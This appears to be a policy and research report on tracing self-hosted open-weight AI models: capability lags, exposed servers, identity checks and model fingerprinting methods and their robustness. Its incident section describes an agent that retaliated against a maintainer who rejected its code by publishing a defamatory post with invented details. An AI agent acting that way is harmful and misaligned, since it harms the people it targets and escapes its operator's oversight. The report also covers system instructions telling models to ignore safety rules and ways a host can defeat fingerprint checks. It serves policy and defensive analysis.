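| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 62 GB | 16 GB | One gaming card |
| A medium-sized model | 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | Two gaming cards |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 470 GB | 118 GB | Two accelerators |
| DeepSeek V4 | About 1.5 trillion | 3,000 GB | 750 GB | Ten accelerators |
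| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | Eighteen accelerators |

Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists Qwen3-235B as having 22 billion active parameters out of 235 billion. The model therefore does about as much calculation for each word as a 22-billion-parameter model, but the computer still has to store all 235 billion. A user who can tolerate slow answers can keep part of a model in ordinary memory instead of on a graphics card.

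A casual abuser who already has a gaming computer can run a model like Gemma 4 after an evening of setup, paying only for electricity. Almost nobody can run Kimi K3 at home. An organised fraud group could buy the hardware for it for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Renting by the hour is far cheaper, but the cloud company may ask for the customer's name.

### How far behind open-weight models are

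People who evade identification by hosting a model themselves can't use the best closed models, because the developers don't release the weights. If open-weight models were much weaker, this alone could deter some misuse. Researchers usually measure the gap as a lag, which is the time since the best closed models first reached the level that open-weight models have reached now.

Estimates of the lag range from about four to eight months. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, found that the best open-weight models released between January and May 2026 lagged by four months on average. The gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly eight months behind the leading American models across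 hacking, software development, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning.

In AISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. AISI also asked models to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI regards this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and because it cannot tell whether a model stalls for lack of hacking skill or because it fails to sustain a long plan.

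| Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, reported by The Decoder | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

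It is unclear whether open-weight models are catching up with closed models in hacking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and its later figure was 4 to 7 months. But closed models made some of their largest advances in hacking in April 2026, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match them. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, was significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models. In benchmarks published by its developer, Moonshot, Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests, according to scaling01. Developers choose which benchmarks to publish, so the government tests are probably a better guide.

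These lags describe the largest open-weight models, so they understate how far behind someone who avoids rented hardware would be. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from up to a year earlier. An adversary therefore has to choose between a model a few months behind the best, which usually needs a data centre and probably a supplier who could identify them, and one that runs unseen at home but may be a year behind.

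How much an adversary loses by doing this depends on the crime. In the earlier worked example, evasion stopped being worthwhile only when the adversary kept less than 15% of the gain. A year-old model can hold a fluent conversation and write a convincing email, so a scammer may lose almost nothing by using one, while someone trying to break into a well-defended company could lose much more. Even there, a few months' delay helps only if the defenders use it to fix their systems. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

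### How common self-hosting is

The largest count of self-hosted models comes from *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS (the research arm of the security company SentinelOne) and Censys (which maps machines reachable over the internet). The researchers looked for Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own hardware. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but an owner can open it to the whole internet by changing one setting. Over 293 days, the researchers recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 exposed servers, or hosts, in 130 countries.

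That total overstates how common self-hosting was at any given time. More than a third of the hosts appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found Ollama on 21,100 hosts on a single day. But the scan also undercounts self-hosting badly, because it cannot detect anyone who kept the default setting. A careful criminal would keep it, so the scan is better evidence of how easy self-hosting has become than of how criminals use it.

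Most of the exposed hosts ran modest models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of hosts. Of the quantised versions, 72% used 4 bits, at which even a 14-billion-parameter model takes about 7 GB. Nearly half of the hosts advertised that their models could use tools, for example to run code or contact other software, which an agent needs to act.

SentinelLABS also found at least 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the total, whose standing instructions told the model to ignore its safety rules. The share of hosts running models without safeguards may be higher, because the researchers could see these instructions only where the server disclosed them and could not tell whether an owner had trained the refusals out of the weights. Public repositories also host models with their safeguards removed. Download counts show interest in these models but do not reliably measure misuse,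 since one download can supply many copies and many downloads may lead to no misuse.

Adversaries who have no hardware can also use exposed hosts, many of which accept requests without a password. An attacker can have one write spam while the owner pays for the electricity. If the host can also reach other services, the attacker's traffic may appear to come from the owner's home, which SentinelLABS calls identity laundering. The scan showed that such abuse is possible but did not measure how often it happens.

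SentinelLABS could not classify the network of between 16% and 19% of hosts, depending on the method, and describes nearly a fifth of this infrastructure as anonymous. That figure is a poor measure of how many operators police could find, because researchers can classify a host as being on a home connection without knowing who owns it, and a court order to the right internet provider might identify the owner of an unclassified host.

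Hosted services are much larger. The daily count of exposed hosts is about 21,000, while a single popular hosted model has millions of customers, though one server may have many users and most self-hosted models are not exposed at all. Open-weight models also often run on hosted services. Epoch AI tested some of them through Fireworks and Together, which run such models for paying customers and so are deployers with accounts and logs. These services are also cheap. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long run of its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Somebody who rents a whole machine pays for it even when it is idle, so self-hosting a large model costs most people more, and those who choose it usually want privacy or control.

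Evidence of criminal use is skewed towards hosted models, because deployers look for misuse and publish what they find. SentinelLABS notes that leading providers have reported criminal groups and state-backed hackers using their services for spam, phishing and intrusions. Nobody can write such reports about private machines, so the cases that surface tend to come from investigators who examine victims' systems. *Apereo hacks show how hard an experienced hacker can go* (Johnson, 2026) reports research by the security company CrowdStrike on a single hacker who used open-source AI tools to breach three organisations in five days, improving the results with human feedback. This is not clear evidence of self-hosting, because open-source tools can send their requests to a hosted model. But it suggests that a skilled person can make up for some of a weaker model's shortcomings, which would narrow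 the capability gap in practice.

### An agent with no known operator

In February 2026, an agent whose operator nobody could name attacked the reputation of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Shambaugh describes the incident in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent, called MJ Rathbun, had submitted a change to matplotlib's code on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. Shambaugh rejected the change because the project required the involvement of a human who understood any new code. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words that accused the maintainer of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact.

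The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people leave an agent running on their own computer for days. Shambaugh wrote that no central actor could shut such agents down, because they use a mix of commercial and open-source models on software already installed on hundreds of thousands of machines. In a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity from GitHub's public records. It had been active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack about eight hours in. This was good evidence that software was at work, but not of whose software it was. Shambaugh asked anyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether it was theirs, and allowed them to reply anonymously.

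The operator eventually replied anonymously. According to The Shamblog, they described the agent as a social experiment and denied telling it to attack anyone or reading the post before it appeared. Shambaugh put the chance that the agent had acted without direction at 75%, with 20% for an operator who ordered or approved the attack and 5% for a human posing as an agent. The operator let the agent run for six more days after the attack. If they are telling the truth, they resemble the careless users in the earlier table, and a visible name might have made them supervise the agent better. If they ordered the attack, they avoided any consequences by staying anonymous.

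The operator's description of the set-up shows that an agent can escape identification without a self-hosted model. The agent software and its accounts were on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept them apart from the operator's personal data. The operator switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. Each provider could have logged some of the requests, and GitHub had the account that published the code. A court might have been able to assemble these records, but Shambaugh had no power to do so. A few clues narrowed down who the operator was, and Shambaugh chose not to publish them.

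An ID from a model provider would have helped only partly, because each provider saw just a series of requests. The files that made MJ Rathbun the same agent from one day to the next were on the operator's machine. An ID that covered the whole agent would have had to come from the operator or the agent software, and GitHub would have had to ask for it. Shambaugh proposes rules for identifying agents and tracing their owners, along with an obligation on platforms to enforce them.

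### Identity checks on rented computers

The main proposal for reaching people who self-host is to check the customers of cloud companies. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argued that the US government should require companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to verify who their customers are, keep records and report high-risk customers. Such a scheme would restore a record of the customer and a way to cut off their access, two of the things self-hosting removes. A cloud company can do this at any time, whereas a government cannot easily take back a chip after its sale.

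Egan and Heim were concerned with the training of new frontier models, and wanted a threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers. Such a threshold would miss nearly everyone who only runs a model. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two calculations per active parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word. Qwen3-235B has 22 billion active parameters, so running it for 100 million tokens, the limit in AISI's network attack, would take about 4.4 × 10¹⁸ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that training the model took 4.8 × 10²⁴, about a million times as many. A rule aimed at misuse would therefore have to cover small rentals, which means checking many students, researchers and businesses for each criminal caught.

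In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a broader check, under which American cloud companies would verify the identity of their foreign customers, whatever they were renting the machines for, and report those who trained certain large models. The proposal did not cover American customers. More recent American initiatives focus on models and agent providers instead of cloud customers. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that it does not yet cover open ones. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act requires the agent's provider to register, not whoever rents out the machine.

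The value of a customer check depends on where the adversary runs the model.

| Where the model runs | Who might identify the operator | What a check on cloud customers adds |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own computer | The internet provider, if the agent goes online | Nothing |
| A cloud company that checks customers | The cloud company | A verified name behind the network address |
| A cloud company abroad that does not check | Perhaps a payment company | Nothing, unless its government adopts a similar rule |
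| A stranger's exposed server | The server's owner, if they keep logs | At best the owner's name, which is the wrong one |

Hardware abroad is easy to find. The exposed hosts SentinelLABS found were in 130 countries, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that a little over 30% of them were in China, with the United States, Germany, France, South Korea, India and Russia also among the leading locations. A scammer loses little by renting a machine on another continent, because a short connection delay hardly affects an email and is tolerable in most other work. Even so, large cloud companies are a more promising place for a check than this spread suggests. By SentinelLABS's broader classification, they held 32% of the exposed hosts, the same share as telecom and residential networks. They also have the accelerators that the largest models need, so a check there would most affect adversaries who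 want a model close to the best.

A cloud company that knows who its customer is usually does not know what the customer is running. A machine that writes scam messages looks much like one that answers support questions, and a company that inspected its customers' work to tell the difference would lose the trust of honest customers. Identity checks help mainly after a complaint, when police have a network address and need a name, and even then a customer with a borrowed or stolen identity would defeat them.

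Treating self-hosting as suspicious also burdens people who do it for legitimate reasons. AISI points out that people who host a model privately do not have to send their data to its developer, and that the developer cannot change or withdraw a model they depend on. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. A company defending itself against such an attack has reason to want a capable model that no outside company can switch off.

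### Automatic IDs for people who self-host

If services begin to require IDs, honest people who run their own agents will need an easy way to get one, or they may have to use a deployer. The automatic issuer that Chan and colleagues suggested, modelled on Let's Encrypt, could work with common software for running models and agents, so that the software requests an ID and attaches it to whatever the agent sends.

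Whether such an ID would deter anyone depends on what the issuer checks. Let's Encrypt can work without staff because a computer can check whether an applicant controls a web address. The natural equivalent for an agent is to check that the applicant holds a particular secret key. A service could then recognise the agent on its next visit and block it if it had misbehaved. But the key would not identify a person, and blocking an ID achieves little if a new one is free and takes seconds to get.

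The issuer could ask for proof of legal identity before issuing an ID, perhaps through a national system like Estonia's. Registration would take an honest operator a few minutes, but a malicious one would need somebody else's identity. The requirement would make the ID useful to the police, but it would exclude people in countries without such a system and people with good reasons to stay anonymous. An intermediary that kept names confidential would reduce the problem for those who need anonymity.

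The issuer would also struggle to verify anything about the agent itself. A deployer controls the model it describes in an ID, but a self-hoster can obtain an ID for one model and then load another. To detect this, the issuer would need some way to recognise the model from its weights or answers. Issuers also cannot force operators to apply. An automatic ID makes registration easy for operators who want it, but the rest will register only if the telephone companies, banks and websites their agents depend on start rejecting unidentified agents.

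## How model fingerprints work, and what fine-tuning and merging do to them

An issuer can't rely on the file name to tell which model a self-hoster is running, because anyone can rename a file. It needs a fingerprint that comes from the model itself and survives the changes people ordinarily make. Most fingerprinting research aims instead to help developers prove that a competitor copied their model. Such a competitor usually sells access to the copy, so the developer can test it, and has assets that a court can reach. A scammer running a model on their own graphics card may not give anyone else access to it or have assets within a court's reach. Identifying a self-hoster's model and proving copying rely on the same techniques, and both depend on how much change a fingerprint can survive.

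### Secrets, quirks and weights

In the most common method, the developer fine-tunes the model before release to give prescribed answers to some unusual, secret questions. Later, the developer puts these questions to a suspect model. A model developed independently is unlikely to give the prescribed answers, so several matches suggest a copy. The verifier needs the secret questions and a way to send them to the suspect model, but doesn't need its weights.

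Two methods from 2024 are the usual baselines. Instructional Fingerprinting trains a model to give the same answer to eight questions that contain strings of rare words. Chain & Hash uses ten ordinary questions and picks each answer with a cryptographic hash, a function that always turns the same input into the same random-looking output.

Newer schemes train the model to respond to a rule instead of a fixed list of questions. If some of the questions leak, the developer can write new ones that follow the same rule. In *CTCC* (2025), the trigger is a contradiction between two turns of a conversation. A user might say that they dislike drinking water and then mention that they drank three bottles today. The researchers trained the model on 500 contradictory conversations, 500 that began the same way but stayed consistent, and 1,000 ordinary ones, so that it would give the secret answer only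 to a contradiction. Training took about an hour on one gaming graphics card. *DNF* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) requires two cues together, such as a request in Shakespearean English with a particular choice of words.

The secret can also be a body of knowledge. *KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains models on more than 300 short texts about the members of two invented families. The verifier supplies the first half of a text and measures how closely the model's continuation matches the real second half. *ForgetMark* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead makes a model forget 100 answers it used to give with confidence. A suspect model that fails to give those answers counts as a match, but a model may also fail because it never knew them. *ForgetMark* reduces this risk by choosing questions that the original model answers very consistently and by using unrelated models to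 set the threshold for a match.

A developer who has already released a model can look for a natural quirk instead. ProFlingo, another method from 2024, searches for a string of text that makes the model answer a common-sense question wrongly in a chosen way. The search requires the original model's weights, but testing a suspect model requires only its answers. The method doesn't change the original model, so it doesn't harm its abilities. However, the strings look like gibberish, so a suspicious operator can easily spot them.

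Other fingerprints are statistical. Xu, Han and Xing (2025), in *EverTracer*, fine-tune a model on 100 ordinary news articles and later test whether a suspect has memorised them. A model that has memorised a text x finds its exact wording more probable than slightly altered versions. The verifier replaces about 30% of the words several times over and calculates:

D(x) = log p(x) − average log p(altered versions of x)

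Some texts score highly on any model because they contain common phrases. The verifier therefore trains a reference model on similar articles, but not these ones, and subtracts the score it gives the same text. On a LLaMA2 model that had been fine-tuned further, the test recognised 76% to 79% of the articles with the reference model and only 12% to 16% without it. The verifier also needs the probabilities the suspect model assigns to words, which a service may not disclose.

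The remaining approach compares the models' weights instead of their answers, so the verifier needs a copy of both models. A direct comparison is unreliable because someone can rearrange a model's weights without changing its answers. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) uses two matrices from the attention layers, which determine how much each word draws on the others. It multiplies the matrices in a way that cancels out such rearrangements, then calculates the product's singular values and eigenvalues, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches space in different directions. The fingerprint consists of the 256 largest values of each kind from each of the first eight layers. The distance between two models is the sum of the differences between their fingerprints, and *SELF* treats a distance below 24 as evidence of common descent. The chat version of Llama 2 7B is 0.8 from the original,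 while the nearest of ten unrelated models is 34.5 away.

Hugging Face has the weights of every model people upload there and could run this comparison on all of them. Police who seize a computer could run it too. But nobody can test a model that someone runs at home, with no public interface, unless they get hold of the machine.

An investigator may be able to question a model through an agent that talks to strangers. In the scam-call example, the investigator could pose as a victim and work a secret question into the conversation. The question might not reach the model word for word, and the operator's instructions could change the reply. The tests described below avoid both problems by querying the model directly.

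A developer who supplies a model to known customers can give each copy its own secret fingerprint, so that if a copy leaks and is found in use, the developer can tell whose it was. The usual obstacle is that every copy needs a separate round of training. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a second network that takes a description of the fingerprint, such as a trigger phrase and a customer's ID, and produces the small change in weights that adds it to the model. On 15 models of up to 7 billion parameters, between 96% and 100% of the fingerprints worked. This method can't trace a copy to a customer if anyone can download the model anonymously.

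### From hits to a match

Verifiers ask several questions because one odd answer could be a coincidence. Suppose that a verifier asks ten and declares a match if at least three hit, meaning that the model gives the prescribed answer. If each question hits with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a match is:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹ − 45p²(1 − p)⁸

The table gives this chance for three values of p, along with the results of a looser and a stricter rule.

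| Chance that each question hits | Match at 1 hit | Match at 3 hits | Match at 5 hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, a modified copy | 99.9% | 94.5% | 62% |
| 0.1, a heavily modified copy | 65% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 0.001, an unrelated model | 1% | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 4 trillion |

For planted questions, the verification rate in research papers is usually the share of questions that hit, which is the first column. A rate of 50% would therefore identify the model about 19 times in 20 under the three-hit rule. The rule also protects innocent people, because a verifier that required only one hit would wrongly accuse one in every hundred unrelated models.

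Asking more questions reduces both missed copies and false matches. With 100 questions and a threshold of five hits, the test identifies a heavily modified copy with p = 0.1 98% of the time, and an unrelated model matches about once in 14 million tests. But planting more secrets can damage the model. When Xu and colleagues doubled the number of forgotten answers from 100 to 200, the model's average score on standard tests fell from 0.631 to 0.593.

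All these figures assume that the questions are independent, but real ones are not. A developer usually plants them in the same round of training, often with the same answer, so a change that breaks the link for one question is likely to break it for the rest. In an extreme case, a modification has a 50% chance of breaking every link and otherwise breaks none. Each question still hits with probability 0.5, but the verifier recognises the model only 50% of the time instead of 94.5%. False matches can also be correlated. If an unrelated model that hits one question always hits them all, it matches once in 1,000 tests instead of once in eight million.

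The figure of 0.001 for unrelated models is also hard to establish. *CTCC* reports no hits from three unmarked models on a test set of about 100 trigger questions, but no hits in 100 questions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At 3%, an unrelated model would reach three hits out of ten about once in 360 tests. A researcher comparing two models might accept that false-positive rate, but it is far too high for a register that screens every uploaded model.

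### What happens to the weights

Fine-tuning can weaken a planted secret even when no one intends it to. Training a model on medical questions, for example, changes many of the weights that the secret answer depends on. People often use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. With either method, the model's behaviour drifts away from what the developer planted, usually further with more training.

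Quantisation damages fingerprints much less because it only rounds each weight slightly. In *CTCC*'s tests, Instructional Fingerprinting still worked every time at 4 bits, and the paper's own scheme never fell below a 98.9% success rate. Chain & Hash did worse on LLaMA3, at 70%. The 4-bit versions that many self-hosters run will therefore usually keep their fingerprints.

Pruning removes weights or whole groups of them to make a model smaller. *CTCC* reports that randomly pruning 20% of LLaMA2 stopped Instructional Fingerprinting from working altogether, while the paper's own scheme kept 91% of its hits. But pruning also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 48 to 73. In the earlier choice model, pruning lowers k, the share of the gain that survives evasion. Fine-tuning may raise k, because people fine-tune a model to make it better at the job they want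 done.

Merging is cheap because it needs no training. In its simplest form, a merged model is a weighted average of two others:

θ = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two models, and α is the share that comes from the first. To see the effect on a fingerprint, suppose that both models descend from the same base model θ₀. The first is the base plus a fingerprint, θ₁ = θ₀ + f, and the second is the base plus some useful training, θ₂ = θ₀ + t. Substituting these gives:

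θ = θ₀ + αf + (1 − α)t

The merged model keeps all of the base but only a fraction α of the change that planted the fingerprint. The hits do not necessarily decline in proportion, because a model tends to give its most probable answer. A planted answer can therefore survive considerable weakening and then disappear quite suddenly when another answer becomes more probable.

By the same formula, merging does not weaken a fingerprint that the developer plants before releasing any model, because both models being merged contain f and their average contains αf + (1 − α)f = f. Diluting a fingerprint requires a close relative without it. Researchers usually test merging with such a relative, often by combining a marked base model with an unmarked one that is already public. An adversary with access to that unmarked model could use it without merging. Fingerprints for individual customers are more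 vulnerable, because two customers could merge their copies and weaken both fingerprints.

Task arithmetic is a more flexible method. It takes each model's changes from the base and adds them with separate multipliers:

θ = θ₀ + γ₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + γ₂(θ₂ − θ₀)

If the multipliers add up to one, as in the tests below, this is the same as plain averaging. If both are close to one, the merged model gets nearly all of each model's changes, including the fingerprint.

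TIES, another merging method, is designed to stop the models' changes from cancelling each other out. It keeps only the largest changes from each model, for example the top 20%. Then, for each weight, it calculates whether the combined change is upwards or downwards and averages only the changes in that direction. If only the fingerprinted model has a large change to a particular weight, there is nothing to average it with, so the change can survive almost whole even when that model's share of the merge is small. Small changes may be removed in the first step.

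### Measured results

The next table covers six schemes from 2025 and 2026. The researchers fine-tuned the marked models on Alpaca, ShareGPT, Dolly and UltraChat, which are public collections of instructions or conversations. The last three columns give the marked model's share of a merged model. In each pair, the first figure is for task arithmetic and the second is for TIES.

| Scheme | Model, and what it was merged with | After fine-tuning | 50% share | 30% share | 10% share |
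|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCC | LLaMA2-7B, WizardMath-7B | Alpaca 41%, ShareGPT 91%, Dolly 97% | 98%, 100% | 7%, 99% | 0%, 96% |
| EverTracer, with articles from AG News | Mistral-7B, its Instruct version | Alpaca 18%, ShareGPT 32%, Dolly 89% | 87%, 99% | 66%, 99% | 26%, 96% |
| DNF, Shakespearean version | Mistral-7B, its Instruct version | Dolly 76%, UltraChat 89% | 97%, 99% | 0%, 59% | 0%, 4% |
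| DNF, Shakespearean version | LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a medical model | Dolly 64%, UltraChat 91% | 87%, 97% | 0%, 78% | 0%, 8% |
| ForgetMark | Mistral-7B, its Instruct version | UltraChat 87% after 1,000 steps, 23% after 20,000 | 100%, 100% | 89%, 100% | 2%, 100% |
| KinGuard (50% is chance) | LLaMA2-7B, WizardMath-7B | Alpaca 69%, ShareGPT 98%, Dolly 62% | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| SELF (distance, match below 24) | Llama2-7B for fine-tuning; for merging, the public model EvoLLM-JP-7B | 0.5 to 12.7 for six public versions | 2.1 to 2.2 from each of three parents; shares not given | – | – |

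An equal merge barely affects most of these fingerprints. When the fingerprinted model's share drops to 30%, plain averaging erases the DNF secret in both models and nearly erases CTCC's, while TIES preserves most of both. CTCC's rate under task arithmetic falls as suddenly as the formula suggests, from 98% at a half share to 67% at 40% and 7% at 30%. An adversary who gives the fingerprinted model a small enough share when averaging will therefore often remove the fingerprint without knowing anything about the secret. One who uses TIES may fail, although DNF's results at a 10% share show that TIES doesn't reliably preserve fingerprints either.

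How well a fingerprint survives fine-tuning depends heavily on the combination of model and data. EverTracer recognised 18% of its articles in a Mistral model after training on Alpaca and 89% after training on Dolly. When Xu and colleagues used articles from a different collection, XSum, the rate on LLaMA3 after training on Alpaca rose from 19% to 96%. A developer must choose the secret before knowing how others will change the model, so a scheme's worst result is more informative than its average.

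Even a low rate, such as Mistral's 18 hits out of 100, can be informative. EverTracer sets its threshold so that at most 5% of articles the model has never seen count as memorised. An unrelated model should therefore produce about five false hits in 100 articles. If the articles were independent, it would score 18 or more only about once in 450,000 tests. They are probably not fully independent, so the true chance of such a score is probably higher.

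Most of these experiments involve light training. The exception is ForgetMark, which Xu and colleagues tested over a longer run. The rate fell to 87% after 1,000 steps, 61% after 5,000 and 23% after 20,000, as the model relearned the answers it had forgotten. Other schemes might hold up better, since they don't depend on the model having forgotten something it can relearn. Still, a high rate after one or two passes through a small dataset is weak evidence that a fingerprint would survive months of training by a company.

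KinGuard's figures are not comparable with the others because they give the chance that the model completes a secret text more accurately than an ordinary one. A model that was never trained on the secret texts should score about 50%, and an unmarked LLaMA2 scored 55%. KinGuard's 62% after training on Dolly is therefore close to no recognition, whereas giving the planted answers to 62% of planted questions would be overwhelming evidence of a fingerprint.

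Weight comparison still works after far more training than planted secrets have been tested against. Meta made CodeLlama, a programming model, by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens, yet the distance between the two is only 12.7, within the threshold of 24. The largest distance that Zhang and colleagues measured for a fine-tuned model was 21.0, for the programming version of Qwen2.5. Severe pruning came closer to the threshold, with a distance of 23.3 for a version of Llama 2 cut from 7 billion to 1.3 billion parameters.

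On LeafBench, a collection of 65 models from seven families, SELF classified 99.6% of cases correctly. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold partly because it gave the highest accuracy on that same benchmark, which slightly inflates the result, but any threshold between 22 and 26 gave more than 99%. The main failure was a merged model with only a small share of TinyLlama. SELF succeeded with EvoLLM-JP, but all three of that model's parents descend from Mistral 7B, and a small distance between relatives shows that they share an ancestor, not that anyone merged these particular models.

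Weight comparison is therefore the most durable of these methods, but it is also the hardest to use against a criminal, who has no reason to hand over the weights. An investigator can check planted questions just by chatting with the model, but ordinary customisation can erase them.

### Same method, different results

Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain & Hash appear in most of these papers as older methods to beat, and their results vary widely.

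| Test | Source | Instructional Fingerprinting | Chain & Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, equal merge with WizardMath | CTCC | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral, equal merge with its Instruct version | EverTracer | 87.5% | 0% |
| LLaMA2, fine-tuned on Dolly | CTCC | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral, fine-tuned on Dolly | DNF | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned on Dolly | KinGuard | 37.5% | 0% |

Both merging tests used task arithmetic, but they ranked the two methods in opposite orders. The base model probably explains much of the difference. In *CTCC*'s fine-tuning tests, Instructional Fingerprinting kept 75% to 100% of its hits on Mistral and none on LLaMA2 or LLaMA3, on every dataset tested. With only eight questions, each one counts for 12.5 percentage points, which exaggerates the contrast.

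The way the researchers rebuilt the older methods may also have put those methods at a disadvantage. *CTCC* reports that the original Instructional Fingerprinting work achieved near-perfect results with a version that requires access to the weights, but about 40% with a version that needs only the model's answers. The rerun used the second version and planted the secret with LoRA instead of training the whole model. When the researchers planted their own secret by training all of LLaMA2's weights, its rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca rose from 41% to 100%, and its rate at a 30% merging share rose from 7% to 81%, though the model's average test score fell from 0.541 to 0.505. Full training might have improved the older methods too.

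There are also fewer separate measurements than the number of papers suggests. The merging figures for the two older methods in *ForgetMark* are identical to those in *EverTracer*, so Zhenhua Xu and colleagues apparently reused them. Xu and Meng Han, both of Zhejiang University, worked on five of the six schemes in the larger table. The designers of each of the six schemes also chose the models, datasets and modifications for testing it. They may have chosen fairly, but they could keep improving their own scheme until it passed, and they had much less reason to do the same for a rival. The largest models in these tests had 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the far larger open-weight models that a capable adversary would prefer.

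The only consistent result is that fine-tuning nearly always erased Chain & Hash, though this too comes from reruns by the same group. These results suggest that a register can't list a single survival rate for a fingerprint, because each rate applies only to one scheme on one model after one kind of change.

### When a modified model is a new one

If a fingerprint still matches after months of retraining, a register may treat the retrained model as the same model. Whether it should is both a legal and a technical question. For example, a company might register a model that a customer then fine-tunes to give medical advice. If the customer's version harms someone, the register needs to show whether the company or the customer is responsible.

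Under the European Union's AI Act, an AI system's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. Providers must register most high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, in a database created by the Act. Anyone else who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. A change is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose.

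This test has little to do with how much the weights have changed. A school could instruct a chatbot to mark exams, which would change its purpose without altering its weights, and every fingerprint would still match. A provider could also retrain a system every month under a plan that the original assessment covered, and the weights might change a great deal while the system remained legally the same. A fingerprint can therefore help establish where a model came from, but it can't settle who is responsible for the system after such changes.

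In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission proposed a more measurable test for general-purpose models. As a rough guide, someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold is easy to apply, but several modest changes can add up to a large one. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, and CodeLlama's 500 billion extra tokens add 25%. Other researchers then trained CodeLlama on about 200 billion more to make Llemma, a mathematics model, which adds 8% to the total so far. For models of the same size, tokens are a fair proxy for computing power, so neither step passes a third, but together they come to 35% of the original training. The guidelines might not cover models this small, so the example only illustrates the arithmetic. SELF measures almost the same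 distance from Llama 2 for CodeLlama (12.66) and Llemma (12.71), so its results don't show that a legal threshold might lie between them.

A register could avoid some of this difficulty by recording descent instead of deciding whether two models are the same. Chan and colleagues' proposed ID already does this by giving a fine-tuned model a new code that links back to the original. Whoever modifies the model still has to report the change, but the register can use a fingerprint to check when they don't. Merged models are harder to record because they have at least two parents, possibly with different owners and licences. Merging also uses almost no computing power, so under the one-third guide a merged model would hardly ever count as new, even if half of its weights came from somebody else's model.

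## Deliberate removal and forgery of fingerprints

The survival rates above mostly measure accidental damage to fingerprints. An adversary who knows how a scheme works can attack the fingerprint directly while changing little else in the model. Such attacks nearly always succeed against planted fingerprints, and the model usually loses little capability.

### Hiding a fingerprint from its owner

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten fingerprinting schemes against a malicious host, a company that has the weights of a fingerprinted model and sells access to it without permission. The owner poses as a customer and asks the secret questions. The host knows which scheme the owner used, but not the specific questions and answers. It wants to keep the owner from identifying the model while still giving its real customers good answers.

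The researchers found four weaknesses, each common to several schemes. Most planted fingerprints rely on exact matching, so the model must repeat a memorised answer word for word. A host can interfere with the model's choice of words to steer it away from its most likely answer. If the owner accepts the secret answer anywhere in the reply, or only a keyword from it, the host has to interfere more heavily. Doing this to every reply also harms ordinary answers, especially short factual ones.

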